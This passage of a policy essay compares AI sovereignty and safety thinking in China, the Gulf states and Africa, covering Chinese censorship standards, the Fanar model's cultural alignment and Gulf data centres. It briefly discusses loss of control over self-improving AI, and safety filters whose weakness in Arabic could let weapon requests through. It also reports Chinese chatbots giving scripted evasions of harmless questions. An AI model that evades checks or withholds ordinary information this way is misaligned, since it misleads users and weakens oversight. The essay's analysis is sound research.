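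A security standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 set out a procedure for carrying out these duties. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, describes the standard's main requirements.

1. The developer filters the training data and follows set methods for labelling it.
2. The developer compiles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. They must cover every type of content the service generates, in every language it supports.
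3. The developer puts in place safeguards against 31 named risks.
4. The developer updates the questions at least once a month. A bank written in January would have nothing about a protest in March.
5. Before launch, the company files the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and has to meet its standards.

Breaches of core socialist values come first in the list of risks and account for eight of its 31 entries. These cover, among other things, content that threatens national security, encourages terrorists or extremists, or weakens the country's unity and stability. The other entries concern discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers, and most would be familiar to a European regulator. The number of entries on a subject is a poor guide to how much it matters to the CAC, though. A company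 is likely to get into more trouble if its chatbot criticises Xi Jinping than if it gives a sloppy answer about tax.

A set of sample questions, sold as a supplement to the standard, gives a better idea of how people close to the process read the political entries. A body that played a key part in drafting the standard helped to write them. According to the China Media Project, the questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity", and academic research or public art can count as extremism. The samples are not part of the standard, so a company could write milder questions, but one that can't launch without filing has a good reason to adopt the strictest reading available.

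The 31 risks are public, unlike the instructions behind Indus. But the Chinese rules protect the government that writes them from criticism, and users in China can't switch to an approved chatbot that follows different rules.

### Three approved models

The China Media Project tested Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek's R1-0528, three chatbots whose makers had signed a Chinese safety pledge or helped draft the standard. Its researcher Alex Colville reports asking them, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang, and the sample questions classify efforts to preserve their culture as a risk to national unity.

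GLM and DeepSeek recommended no programmes and instead gave a stock reply about how hard the government was working to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen suggested some Uyghur programmes, but it also promoted government-sponsored ones and praised Uyghur culture "within the boundary of maintaining national unity and social harmony". When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, GLM answered that no such process existed.

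This was a small test. The report describes two questions, gives no sign that they were repeated many times, and doesn't compare the answers with those of Western models. The models are also now more than a year old. Still, the Uyghur question is revealing because it doesn't ask for a political opinion, and a student looking for a summer programme would get no useful answer. Colville put the question to DeepSeek through OpenRouter, an outside service, which suggests that the stock reply came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's own website. Wang cites wider testing that found refusals, evasions and official phrasing on Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi. Researchers have separately gathered evidence on whether these habits persist when foreign companies adapt Chinese models.

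The answers also bear on what "narrative control" means in China. Yang worries that Western companies will erase the memories of colonised peoples, but in this test Chinese models steered a question about a minority's culture back to the state's account of it.

### Chen Jian on digital colonialism

Chen Jian (2025), who teaches Marxism at Donghua University in Shanghai, makes a Marxist case against Western digital colonialism in *人工智能时代数字殖民主义的生成原因与中国应对*, an article on the causes of digital colonialism and China's response. Chen defines digital colonialism much as Kwet does, but names only Western capitalist powers and their technology companies as the colonisers. Chen argues that they dominate through their head start in data, platforms and technical standards.

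Chen explains digital colonialism through Lenin's theory of imperialism. Capitalist companies seek monopolies because monopolies are the most profitable. In the digital economy they exploit their own workers, by monitoring them and promising rewards for performance, until they can produce more than the home market can absorb. They then move surplus capital to poorer countries, where it earns more, and this postpones a crisis at home. On this view, better regulation in Washington wouldn't solve the problem, because digital colonialism will last as long as capitalism does. Chen expects it to fail when the world market can't absorb the surplus either.

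Digital colonialism is also harder to see than traditional colonialism, because people willingly hand over their data for free services. Chen describes the big platforms as a new enclosure movement, in which anyone who wants to trade or talk online must pay rent to whoever owns the cloud.

The rent argument is the strongest part, since a small business often has little choice about which platform to sell through. The claim about surplus capital fits AI badly. *The Rise of "Sovereign AI" in the Global South and China's Cooperative Responses* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), by two Fudan University scholars who share many of Chen Jian's concerns, reports that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres by June 2025, most of them in the rich North. Africa had less than 1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity. If companies were escaping a glut at home by moving capital to poor countries, Africa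 should have a larger share. It could as easily complain of too little foreign investment.

Chen Jian also wrongly claims that all the world's data must pass through the United States because the internet's main root server is there. Root servers help computers look up addresses and don't carry the traffic. An email between two offices in Shanghai need not leave the city. American companies and agencies do have unusual access to the world's data, but for other reasons, such as the market share of American cloud companies.

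Chen's remedies start with a "digital community with a shared future", an extension of Xi's foreign-policy slogan. Governments would cooperate against technology monopolies, set common rules for digital capital and create a global council for digital stability. The model would be the Digital Silk Road, the programme of digital projects abroad that Xi announced in 2017. Chen asserts that AI will benefit humanity if China promotes it and bring disaster if Western powers do.

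That asymmetry comes from the definition, which counts only Western capitalist powers as digital colonisers. Senegal's Chinese-built data centre could never be an example of digital colonialism, whatever the terms of its contract. Couldry and Mejias allow for Chinese colonisers, and Malhotra names Alibaba and Huawei. Chen could reply that a socialist state restrains its companies and doesn't live off other nations. But Huawei and Alibaba also sell abroad for profit, and Chen's criteria (who controls the data, who owns the platform and who sets the standards) could be used to test their contracts.

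### What Fudan's scholars think China can offer

Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin are more careful, and separate sovereign AI from "AI sovereignty". AI sovereignty is a state's legal claim to have the final say over AI on its territory. Sovereign AI is what a state does to make that claim real, such as training engineers or passing laws. Sovereign AI doesn't require a state to own every component. Zhang and Chen want governments to have enough control to cooperate with foreigners without being at their mercy, which they call "open strategic autonomy".

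Like Singh and Sengupta, Zhang and Chen draw on Carl Schmitt's idea that the sovereign is whoever decides in an emergency. AI changes within weeks while laws take years, and even a model's designers can't fully predict or explain what it does. When something goes wrong, a government may not know whom to hold responsible or how to stop the harm. Zhang and Chen therefore see uncontrollable AI as a threat to sovereignty, because the state could lose its ability to decide.

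The paper blames much of the South's weakness on the way the North makes the rules. It reports that 118 countries are almost entirely absent from discussions of AI governance, and that employees of companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM held more than 60 percent of the key posts in the working group behind an international standard for managing AI systems. It also finds that only 27 percent of countries in the Global South have a national AI strategy, and that none of those strategies addresses AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons or the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

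According to Zhang and Chen, China offers open models combined with local deployment. Poorer countries can download models from DeepSeek or Alibaba, adapt them cheaply and run them at home. Zhang and Chen add that openness lets governments inspect a model's logic and make sure its answers fit local values. This overstates what a download provides, because nobody can tell from a model's parameters how it will answer questions about Taiwan. But a government can test the answers and retrain the model, which is much more than it can do with a closed American one.

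In their case study of Indonesia, Zhang and Chen describe how the payments company GoTo Financial moved its systems in 2025 to Alibaba Cloud's data centre in Jakarta, which keeps all its data in Indonesia. They present this as a balance between sovereignty and openness. The data are now under Indonesian law, but a Chinese company runs the machines. If dependence on Amazon is a risk because Washington could use it as a weapon, then Indonesians have to ask whether Beijing could do the same with Alibaba. Zhang and Chen say that China respects each country's chosen path and, unlike the United States, doesn't use technology to contain others. That is China's declared policy, but it gives Indonesia no protection if the policy changes.

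### The action plan and the cooperation organisation

Beijing's official proposals share much of this language but generally leave out the Leninism. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, presented in October 2023, called on states to respect one another's sovereignty and laws. A 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to Wang, it proposes a UN-centred system based on national sovereignty, with support for developing countries to pursue AI in line with their own conditions. At the same conference, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely seat.

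The proposals respond to a real complaint. Zhang and Chen report that more than 140 countries, most of them in the Global South, co-sponsored a 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity-building that China had drafted. A government with few engineers and no frontier company may well prefer an organisation that offers training and computing over a summit about extinction. Basing the organisation in Shanghai fits less well with the principle that the UN should be at the centre, because it would give China some of the influence over membership, staff and agenda that it objects to when Western governments have it. How much influence China gained would depend on the organisation's voting rules and its relationship to the UN.

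Xi addressed the 2026 conference himself. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a release from the party-owned newspaper Global Times, reports his call to guide AI "with human wisdom and international consensus". It opens with four questions about how to coexist with thinking machines, keep algorithmic decisions secure, stop technology from outpacing ethics and close the gap between rich and poor.

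Wang mainly objects to what the proposals omit. The action plan asks governments to protect privacy and data but doesn't mention access to information or freedom of expression. A sovereignty principle protects a state from other states but doesn't protect citizens from their own government. The partnership can also come with political commitments. In an action plan between China and African governments that Wang quotes, the African side commits to the one-China principle and to "firm support" on China's core interests. Wang also argues that Beijing talks about inclusive AI while using minority-language models for surveillance.

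Some of the evidence for a gap between rhetoric and practice is weaker. Wang faults China for not signing the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but China isn't a member of the Council and took no part in the negotiations. She also notes that China declined to endorse a declaration on military AI in early 2026, as did the United States.

### Losing control

Concern about catastrophic risks from AI began in China with a few scientists in the late 2010s. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, traces how this concern reached the edge of government. Chinese experts attended the Bletchley summit and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In February 2025 they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association on the sidelines of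 the Paris summit. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but it tested no models and mainly represented China abroad when the paper appeared. Singer and colleagues think its leaders are genuinely worried about catastrophe and that the government backed them largely because it wanted to take part in international discussions. They also saw signs in a 2025 speech by Xi that the association might be influencing the leadership.

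The scientists' warnings have become more specific. In April 2026 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London, at the fifth in a series of dialogues that the four had founded in 2023. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), reports their joint warning that, on current trends, groups with limited technical ability could within a year acquire some of the cyberattack methods that only states have had. The signatories asked governments to cooperate against this threat and the misuse of AI in biology.

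Not every Chinese scholar welcomes such warnings. Yang Xiaotong describes the mainstream academic view as optimistic, because today's AI has no self-awareness and can't replace people as workers or friends. Yang also lists the belief that AI will replace humans among the "erroneous" currents of thought that contribute to ideological risk. If officials took that view, they could treat a scientist who warned of extinction as a threat to political security.

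### The Safety Governance Framework, from 1.0 to 3.0

So far the official documents have moved the other way. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC's guidance and issued the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds that version 2.0, issued in September 2025, shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment, where Sheehan and Singer work, lists Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors, along with leading laboratories and universities. Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards.

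TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) succeeded version 2.0 on 14 September 2026, and its preface contains one of the clearest official Chinese statements on the dangers of AI. The preface says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that AI-assisted attacks are upsetting the balance between hackers and defenders. It adds that AI already shows signs of improving itself, so people should be alert to whether the speed and direction of its development will exceed human foresight and control. "Preventing loss of control" is part of one of the framework's five governing principles, and the longest appendix deals with the risks of AI agents. The framework also says it seeks answers to AI's four "questions of the times", apparently the ones that Global Times lists.

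The framework still calls innovation the "first priority", and it is guidance, not law. Geopolitechs' commentary on version 2.0, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, argues that the academic debate seems to have had little influence on policy. The CAC hasn't rushed to add binding rules, and the annual updates let it keep its influence without them. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an official account, presents version 2.0 as a response to both the opportunities and the risks of AI's rapid development.

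Publicity for version 3.0 left out its boldest part, on systems that improve themselves. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement from the state news agency Xinhua, promises that AI will be "safe and controllable" but does not mention such systems. China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) concentrates on the duties of companies and regulators. India's publicity office treated loss of control in much the same way. In the radio report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, admits that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for back doors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's guardrails.

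### Do the same words mean the same thing?

Carnegie's researchers see Chinese and Western concerns converging. Sheehan argues that the loose official term "AI *anquan*" has begun to cover international worries, including existential risk. Singer found a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers, pointing to a December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, to test their models for safety. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further and wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

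Colville, writing for the China Media Project, replies that in China the words primarily mean the security of the regime. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge also contributed to the generative AI standard, so they knew what regulators meant by *anquan*. He accepts that dialogue about catastrophe is worthwhile but objects that Westerners read their own meaning into a Chinese document.

He is right about the binding rules. Models reach the Chinese public through a filing process whose standard puts political content first. Its 31 risks don't include a model's ability to help build a pathogen or escape human control. The nearest entry is terrorism and extremism, which the sample questions stretch to cover art and scholarship. Tang's essay shows that this use of "security" is party doctrine, not just one regulator's usage. Clark's sentence is too simple because it leaves out the risk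 that Chinese law makes companies take most seriously.

The inference from the pledge is weaker. A company can work on a censorship standard in March and still mean what it said about dangerous capabilities in December. Framework 3.0, which appeared after Colville wrote, is also hard to interpret as a veiled reference to regime security, because its passage on self-improving AI concerns human foresight and control. TC260 was responsible for both the framework and the standard, so the same committee uses *anquan* in both senses and seems to mean both. Singer and colleagues found that some of the association's members similarly test both whether a model's answers would harm China's image and whether it could help someone make dangerous chemicals.

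Carnegie makes a stronger case for convergence in stated concerns than in policy. Its researchers mostly acknowledge this, describing safety as secondary to economic growth and noting the lack of binding tests for frontier models. Much of the disagreement is about emphasis, since Sheehan and Singer track how official thinking changes, while Colville describes what a company must do to launch a chatbot.

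They do differ over whether political control is itself a danger. Colville borrows a definition of catastrophic risk that includes AI helping authoritarian governments to "manipulate information flows" and shape public opinion. By that definition, a Chinese developer that complies fully with the standard adds to the risk, whereas Tang would call the same compliance security. Better translation won't resolve this disagreement, but the two governments could still agree on pathogens.

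The two meanings could also conflict. A company that must refresh its political questions every month has less time to test for dangerous capabilities. A government that treats bad news as a threat to stability may also be slow to publish an AI accident. Singer and colleagues are optimistic because they hope the scientists' influence will eventually reach domestic rules. That influence would be visible in the filing process. If the CAC rejected a politically flawless model because it gave too much help with a virus, that would be strong evidence against Colville's reading.

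## The Gulf states: Arabic models, cultural values and sovereignty through partnership

Chinese regulators worry about what a chatbot might say, while Gulf ministers talk more about the danger of missing out on AI. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' AI minister, has told audiences that the Middle East fell behind Europe because Ottoman rulers kept out the printing press, under pressure from calligraphers who feared for their jobs. Some historians doubt there was ever such a ban. The moral of the story is that a region that hesitates ends up adopting other people's technology late and reading other people's accounts of itself. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have responded by paying for their own Arabic models and buying American hardware to run them.

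### What goes wrong in Arabic

The cultural argument for these models begins with a shortage of Arabic text. *Fanar 2.0*, the technical paper on Qatar's national model (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), puts Arabic at about 0.5 percent of web content and English at about 46 percent, although more than 400 million people speak Arabic. Scientific and technical writing in Arabic is especially scarce. Much of the remaining text is classical, religious or news prose, but people chat in dialects that have no standard spelling and that speakers from elsewhere may not understand.

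Developers fill the gap with translation. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that natural Arabic made up about 19 percent of the text used to adapt the newest Emirati model to the language, while translated and synthetic Arabic made up about 38 percent. A language model produced the parallel dialect text by translating English conversations. The parallel Arabic and English text in *Jais 2* (2026) included UN documents and the subtitles of about 4,000 TED talks. This weakens the cultural argument for Arabic models, because a model can become fluent from such material and still learn American ideas of a good career or marriage.

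Dialect remains a weak point even for models designed around Arabic. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) tested models on cultural common sense and found that Arabic-centred and multilingual models did much better in standard Arabic than in dialect, while proprietary models did about equally well in both. This weakens the argument that only a regional model can understand everyday Arabic speech.

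Religion and social norms are a separate problem. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) distinguishes knowing facts about a culture from respecting its norms. Readers may forgive a chatbot that gets a fact about a festival wrong, but a reply that breaks a norm can feel insulting. For example, if asked whether it is all right to eat frog meat, a model that reflects Western norms might answer that frog is safe and a delicacy. This is harmless as health advice but conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies.

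### Falcon, Jais, ALLaM and Fanar

The UAE has two families of models, Falcon and Jais. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, became known in 2023 for Falcon, an open-weight model trained mainly on English, and added Arabic versions later. MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, developed Jais with the American chipmaker Cerebras and a company from the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. The third generation of Jais, published in November 2026, has six models. Its developers say the largest, with 375 billion parameters, is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on Arabic tests.

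Jais 3 has the best claim of the four to a local origin. Its developers started from K2 Horizon, a family of models that the same university's Institute of Foundation Models had trained, and released intermediate versions, training logs and code along with the finished models. The Arabic training raised scores by 9 to 35 points over K2 Horizon.

The Saudi government's data and AI authority, SDAIA, began the ALLaM project. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), some ALLaM models started from Meta's Llama 2 and others from scratch. SDAIA worked with IBM to offer them on IBM's watsonx platform. In *ALLaM* (2024), the developers credit translated data for part of their success. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025) describes how HUMAIN, the state-backed company, then built its HUMAIN Chat service on the 34-billion-parameter version.

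According to *Fanar* (2025), Qatar's communications ministry sponsors Fanar to enable sovereign AI. The Qatar Computing Research Institute builds and runs it, and Abbas and colleagues claim "no dependency on external AI providers". Yet the main model in version 2.0 began as Google's open-weight Gemma, and the team trained it on 256 Nvidia processors. They say proprietary models had only minor supporting roles, such as labelling images, but their list of the models that scored training data includes OpenAI's GPT-4o.

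The claim is misleading about where Fanar comes from. But the team runs its models on machines it controls, so Qatar has largely dealt with Krishnan's first worry, the kill switch, for the model it already has. How far it dealt with his second worry, foreign assumptions inside a model, depended on what the team did after downloading Gemma.

### How the Fanar team taught a model Arab norms

The paper on Fanar 2.0 and the paper on its filter, FanarGuard, describe the process in unusual detail.

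1. The team continued Gemma's training on about 120 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of selected text, with roughly equal amounts of Arabic and English and some computer code. Earlier filtering had removed advertisements, adult content and incoherent text.
2. They searched the logs of Fanar's public chat service for answers that users had flagged as out of keeping with Arab norms. They sorted these into themes, which included family life, gender roles, control over one's body, minorities, religion and politics, and then added further topics.
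3. Language models wrote questions on each topic, and other models answered them. One instruction asked for answers that fitted norms prevalent in Arab and Middle Eastern societies, and another asked for answers that reflected Western ones. Some of the answering models were "uncensored" versions that would readily write what a normal chatbot refuses to. For the filter, this produced 22,264 questions and about 134,000 examples in English, which Google Translate turned into Arabic.
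4. A panel of models marked the answers from 1 to 5. For cultural fit, the filter's developers kept the lowest mark on the panel, so one stern judge was enough to pull an answer down. In the data for Fanar itself, a preferred answer had to beat the rejected one by at least a point.
5. The team then post-trained Fanar on about 280,000 such pairs, using a method called direct preference optimisation. Some pairs set a real reply that a user had disliked against an improved version.
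6. FanarGuard, a smaller model, checks what goes into the system and what comes out. It gives one score for harmlessness and another for cultural alignment, and whoever runs the service decides how low a score has to be before it blocks a reply.
7. People then rated 1,448 pairs of questions and answers to test the filter. On the five-point scale, FanarGuard's marks differed from theirs by 0.79 points on average, and the raters differed from one another by 0.80.

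The team had left Quranic verses out of the training data but found in users' logs that Fanar quoted them anyway. They so trained it to put markers around each verse, which lets other software check the wording. A separate component, Fanar-Sadiq, handles questions about Islamic law, prayer times, inheritance and zakat, the alms that Muslims owe.

### Whose norms does the model learn?

People took part mainly at the beginning, when users complained, and at the end, when raters tested the filter. In between, four foreign models judged tens of thousands of times whether an answer suited Arab values. Two came from Alibaba in China, one from Google and one from the Canadian company Cohere. The human test is some reassurance that the models judged well, but their scores typically differed from the human raters' by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, a large gap. The human raters disagreed with one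 another just as much, so there may be no single Arab view for a filter to learn on many of these questions.

Keleg (2025), in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, criticizes developers of Arabic models for often treating Arabs as if they shared one culture. Fatehkia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't try to capture differences between Arab communities and look instead for sharp contrasts with the West. Their method may therefore exaggerate the contrast, because it assigns one "Arab" answer and one "Western" answer even to topics on which Arabs disagree.

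In one of the paper's published examples, someone writes in Arabic that their parents disapprove of their lifestyle and asks whether to move away. The reply says it is fine to set boundaries, or to leave for their mental health. The paper labels this safe but culturally misaligned. It gives the same label to a Caribbean cake recipe that includes rum, and to an answer that calls sex before marriage a personal choice. It classes a song in the style of the Quran as unsafe. Withholding the cake recipe does little harm, but the person asking about their parents may be in real trouble. Complaints from users who disliked such advice shaped the filter, and users who were grateful for it had no reason to flag it.

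The defence of Indus, that American models aren't neutral either, applies to Fanar too. Fanar's developers have also been more open than many others. Fatehkia and colleagues published their list of topics and their test questions, which Sarvam had not done for Indus when the supposed prompt leaked. But their definition of culture includes "political sensitivities" and a ministry pays for the project, so the methods used to avoid offending users could also be used to shield ministers from criticism.

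The test results suggest that the training changed Fanar's values more than its knowledge. On ACVA, a test of Arab cultural values, Fanar scored 82.7, against 80.2 for Google's finished version of Gemma and 79.5 for Meta's Llama 3.3. On a test of knowledge about Arab culture, Llama scored 74.7 and Fanar 72.7, and Llama also did slightly better on Islam. Llama is more than twice Fanar's size, which may explain its higher knowledge scores. Fanar's lead was much wider on the team's own test of cultural alignment, but that test is likely to resemble what the team trained the model to do.

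### Officials, clerics and the Saudi public

The region's public documents on AI ethics combine religious concerns with ones familiar from EU policy. SDAIA's guidelines on generative AI stress responsible design, human oversight and transparency, and the authority is also supposed to keep innovation in line with Saudi values. In 2024, SDAIA and ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, launched a Riyadh charter on AI for the Islamic world. The cleric Abdallah bin Bayyah, who chairs the UAE's fatwa council, also leads the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which joined the Vatican-backed Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2023. The text calls for AI that is transparent, inclusive, impartial and secure, and it leaves out theology, so Catholics, Jews and Muslims could all sign it.

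Commentary in the Emirati press sometimes presents the country as an investor rather than a victim. In August 2026 the Dubai daily Al Bayan asked in an Arabic headline how Emirati investment had turned a loss-making company into a technological jewel in America.

*Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on ordinary Saudis' views. It surveyed 330 nationals between June and August 2025 and found that 64.8 percent viewed generative AI positively, 30.9 percent were neutral and 4.2 percent were negative. Respondents worried about privacy, inaccurate answers, overreliance, and the loss of skills or jobs. In optional comments, some asked for models that respect Islamic principles, and one complained of "a lack of quality Arabic content and local culture".

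The survey is weak evidence about the country as a whole. The researchers recruited people through WhatsApp, LinkedIn, X and QR codes in busy parts of Riyadh, which helps explain why 93 percent already used generative AI and nearly two-thirds had a bachelor's degree. The multiple-choice list of concerns also had no option for losing control of AI or for depending on foreign companies. Respondents who feared either had to write it in, and only 34 people left usable closing comments. The survey does show that a minority of respondents raised cultural complaints without prompting, and that these complaints coexist with heavy use of the tools.

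The phrase "digital colonialism" is used in the region. Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, published an opinion article by Kwet in 2019 with the phrase in its headline. But it suits Gulf governments less well than campaigners in Nairobi. Britain ran the foreign relations of Bahrain, Qatar and the emirates until 1971, but most of Saudi Arabia never had a European ruler. Gulf states also own stakes in companies that could be cast as colonisers. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has a stake in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has one in Anthropic. The Fanar papers describe scarcity and neglect, with too little Arabic on the web and global model builders that give Arabic too little attention. They propose building Arabic models, which Gulf states can do without opposing the companies that sell the chips.

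### American chips and Iranian drones

The Gulf states' access to American AI chips comes with conditions. G42 had close ties to Chinese suppliers until its chief executive said in late 2023 that it would phase out their hardware to keep its American partners. The UAE then lobbied the US government for years for access to the best AI chips, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), and the Trump administration eventually gave it the same access as European countries. In May 2025 Donald Trump was in Abu Dhabi to see the plans for a data-centre complex that would draw five gigawatts, with OpenAI as its first tenant. HUMAIN is also building data centres in Saudi Arabia with Nvidia and AMD. If the US government withdrew access, the chips already in the Gulf would keep working but would be hard to replace as they aged.

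G42 now sells computing to others. Ghosh (2026), in *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*, reports that it signed an agreement to deploy an AI supercomputer in India. The machine runs on chips from Cerebras, so the pact challenges American cloud companies but still relies on American hardware. Indians get an alternative to Amazon and more room to bargain, but their new supplier needs Washington's goodwill, so Krishnan's question about who holds the kill switch now applies to two foreign governments. The deal is close to ideal for the Emiratis, who feared being left out of AI and now rent it to others. By Kwet's criteria, which depend on who owns the infrastructure, it also makes an Emirati company one of the colonisers.

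The war with Iran made the risks of the American partnership clear. At the start of March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack, Iran attacked American data centres in the Gulf with swarms of drones. More than six months later, damaged Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to the Hindustan Times article. AWS had told customers to move their data elsewhere, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that the UAE was considering building underground. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said they had targeted Amazon's main hub in Bahrain, a claim that TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributed only to them. OpenAI had still not signed its lease in September.

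*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers will never get their data back. Cloud companies normally guard against accidents by spreading copies across several sites in the same region. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that this fails when an attack destroys more than one of them. A copy in another country would have been safe. That is uncomfortable for supporters of sovereign AI in every region, because keeping data at home protects it from foreign courts and spies but leaves it exposed to military attack. In 2025, Saudi Arabia drafted a law to let foreign governments store data in the kingdom under their own laws, but it will now be harder to persuade them to do so.

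Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, puts much of the blame on the United States. It argues that Washington treated investment in the data centres as a "loyalty test" and then put them to military use, which made them targets. The timing of the drones fits this, but Iran had a simpler reason to strike, since the sites would have been expensive, American and within range even without military customers. Under either explanation, a Gulf government that hosts American computing risks attack by some of America's enemies. Singh and Sengupta's sovereignty index leaves out that risk and would raise the UAE's score for the computing capacity inside its borders.

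### Catastrophic risk in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both signed the Bletchley declaration, but Emirati organisations made more specific promises. At the Seoul summit in 2024, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute joined OpenAI, Google and others in pledging to say in advance which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that threshold. In 2025, G42 published a framework that covers the risk of its models helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks. These promises are voluntary, and the companies judge for themselves whether they have kept them. Still, they show that fear of being left behind hasn't stopped Gulf organisations from addressing severe AI risks, though the companies may have made them partly to do business with American suppliers that had made the same pledge.

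*SalamahBench* (2026), a set of Arabic safety tests, finds that the published methods for Fanar and ALLaM emphasise cultural and linguistic alignment over explicit training against harm. In the Fanar team's comparison of nine models, Fanar came second on safety overall and resisted attempts to trick it much better than Google's Gemma did. But it scored lowest in the category called "safety and alignment", in which a small ALLaM model scored highest. So a model isn't necessarily unsafe because its developers have published little about safety.

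The strongest link between the cultural projects and catastrophic risk is that safeguards built for English can work much less well in Arabic. Abbas and colleagues ran several safety filters on the same tests in both languages and compared their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a filter catches more harmful text and raises fewer false alarms. MD-Judge fell from 0.85 in English to 0.29 in Arabic, and WildGuard fell from 0.86 to 0.57. A request for help with a weapon could therefore get past such a filter because it was written in Arabic. FanarGuard scored 0.83 in English and 0.82 in Arabic. PolyGuard, a multilingual filter from outside the Gulf, did equally well in Arabic, so closing the gap takes training in Arabic, which a laboratory in California could do as well as one in Doha.

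## Africa: data extraction, foreign infrastructure and development first

Most African governments share the Gulf governments' fear of being left behind in AI but can't spend billions to avoid it. African scholars, trade unionists and columnists tend to worry more about extraction. They argue that Africa exports raw data and low-paid labour and buys back finished services designed with little thought for African languages or values. Ministers talk mainly about growth. In India a senior civil servant warns about the kill switch, but in much of Africa talk of digital colonialism comes from outside government.

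### Birhane on algorithmic colonisation

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian researcher who was then a doctoral student in Dublin, was one of the first to make this argument about AI, in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020). She argues that technology companies, seeking profit, now dominate African societies through software and infrastructure, much as colonial states once did through force.

Birhane's first example is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was using satellite images and computer vision to map where people live across most of Africa, which the company presented as humanitarian work. She objects that Facebook appointed itself the authority on the continent's population. The example is better evidence of a lack of consent than of extraction, since Facebook later gave the maps away and aid agencies have used them to plan vaccinations.

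Her medical example is stronger. Mammograms save lives in rich countries, but a 2019 study that she cites found them a poor way to reduce deaths from breast cancer in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, often arrive with advanced disease and have fewer treatments. Examination by hand does more good there. Even accurate imported software for reading mammograms might therefore help few of a clinic's patients.

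Birhane also dislikes talk of "mining" Africa's data, because it hides the people the data describe. Lending apps, for instance, assess borrowers by their browsing history, location and dealings with others.

She objects to a business model in which a few large companies impose their own values and crowd out local products, not to AI itself or even to AI from the West. She praises a Kenyan researcher's model that detects early disease in cassava plants. She also criticizes African enthusiasts. At a technology conference in Tangier in 2019, she writes, delegates applauded each new application while the few people who raised possible harms struggled to be heard.

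Much of this argument holds without the word "colonisation". *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), a paper on the cost of overseeing AI that somebody else owns, cites Birhane's work and similar research only as a reason to expect that unequal access to AI will last. It sets aside the moral claims about colonialism. That expectation looks sound six years after Birhane wrote.

In *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development* (2024), Aishat Salami, a technology consultant in Lagos, describes the same loop as Kwet, with much of the money coming from advertisers who pay to reach African users. Facebook's Free Basics programme offered poor countries free access to a limited part of the internet. According to Salami, it also let the company collect information about users' habits while showing them mostly Western content. She puts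 some of the blame on African governments. When she wrote, only 36 of the continent's 54 countries had data-protection laws, and only 26 had an authority to enforce them.

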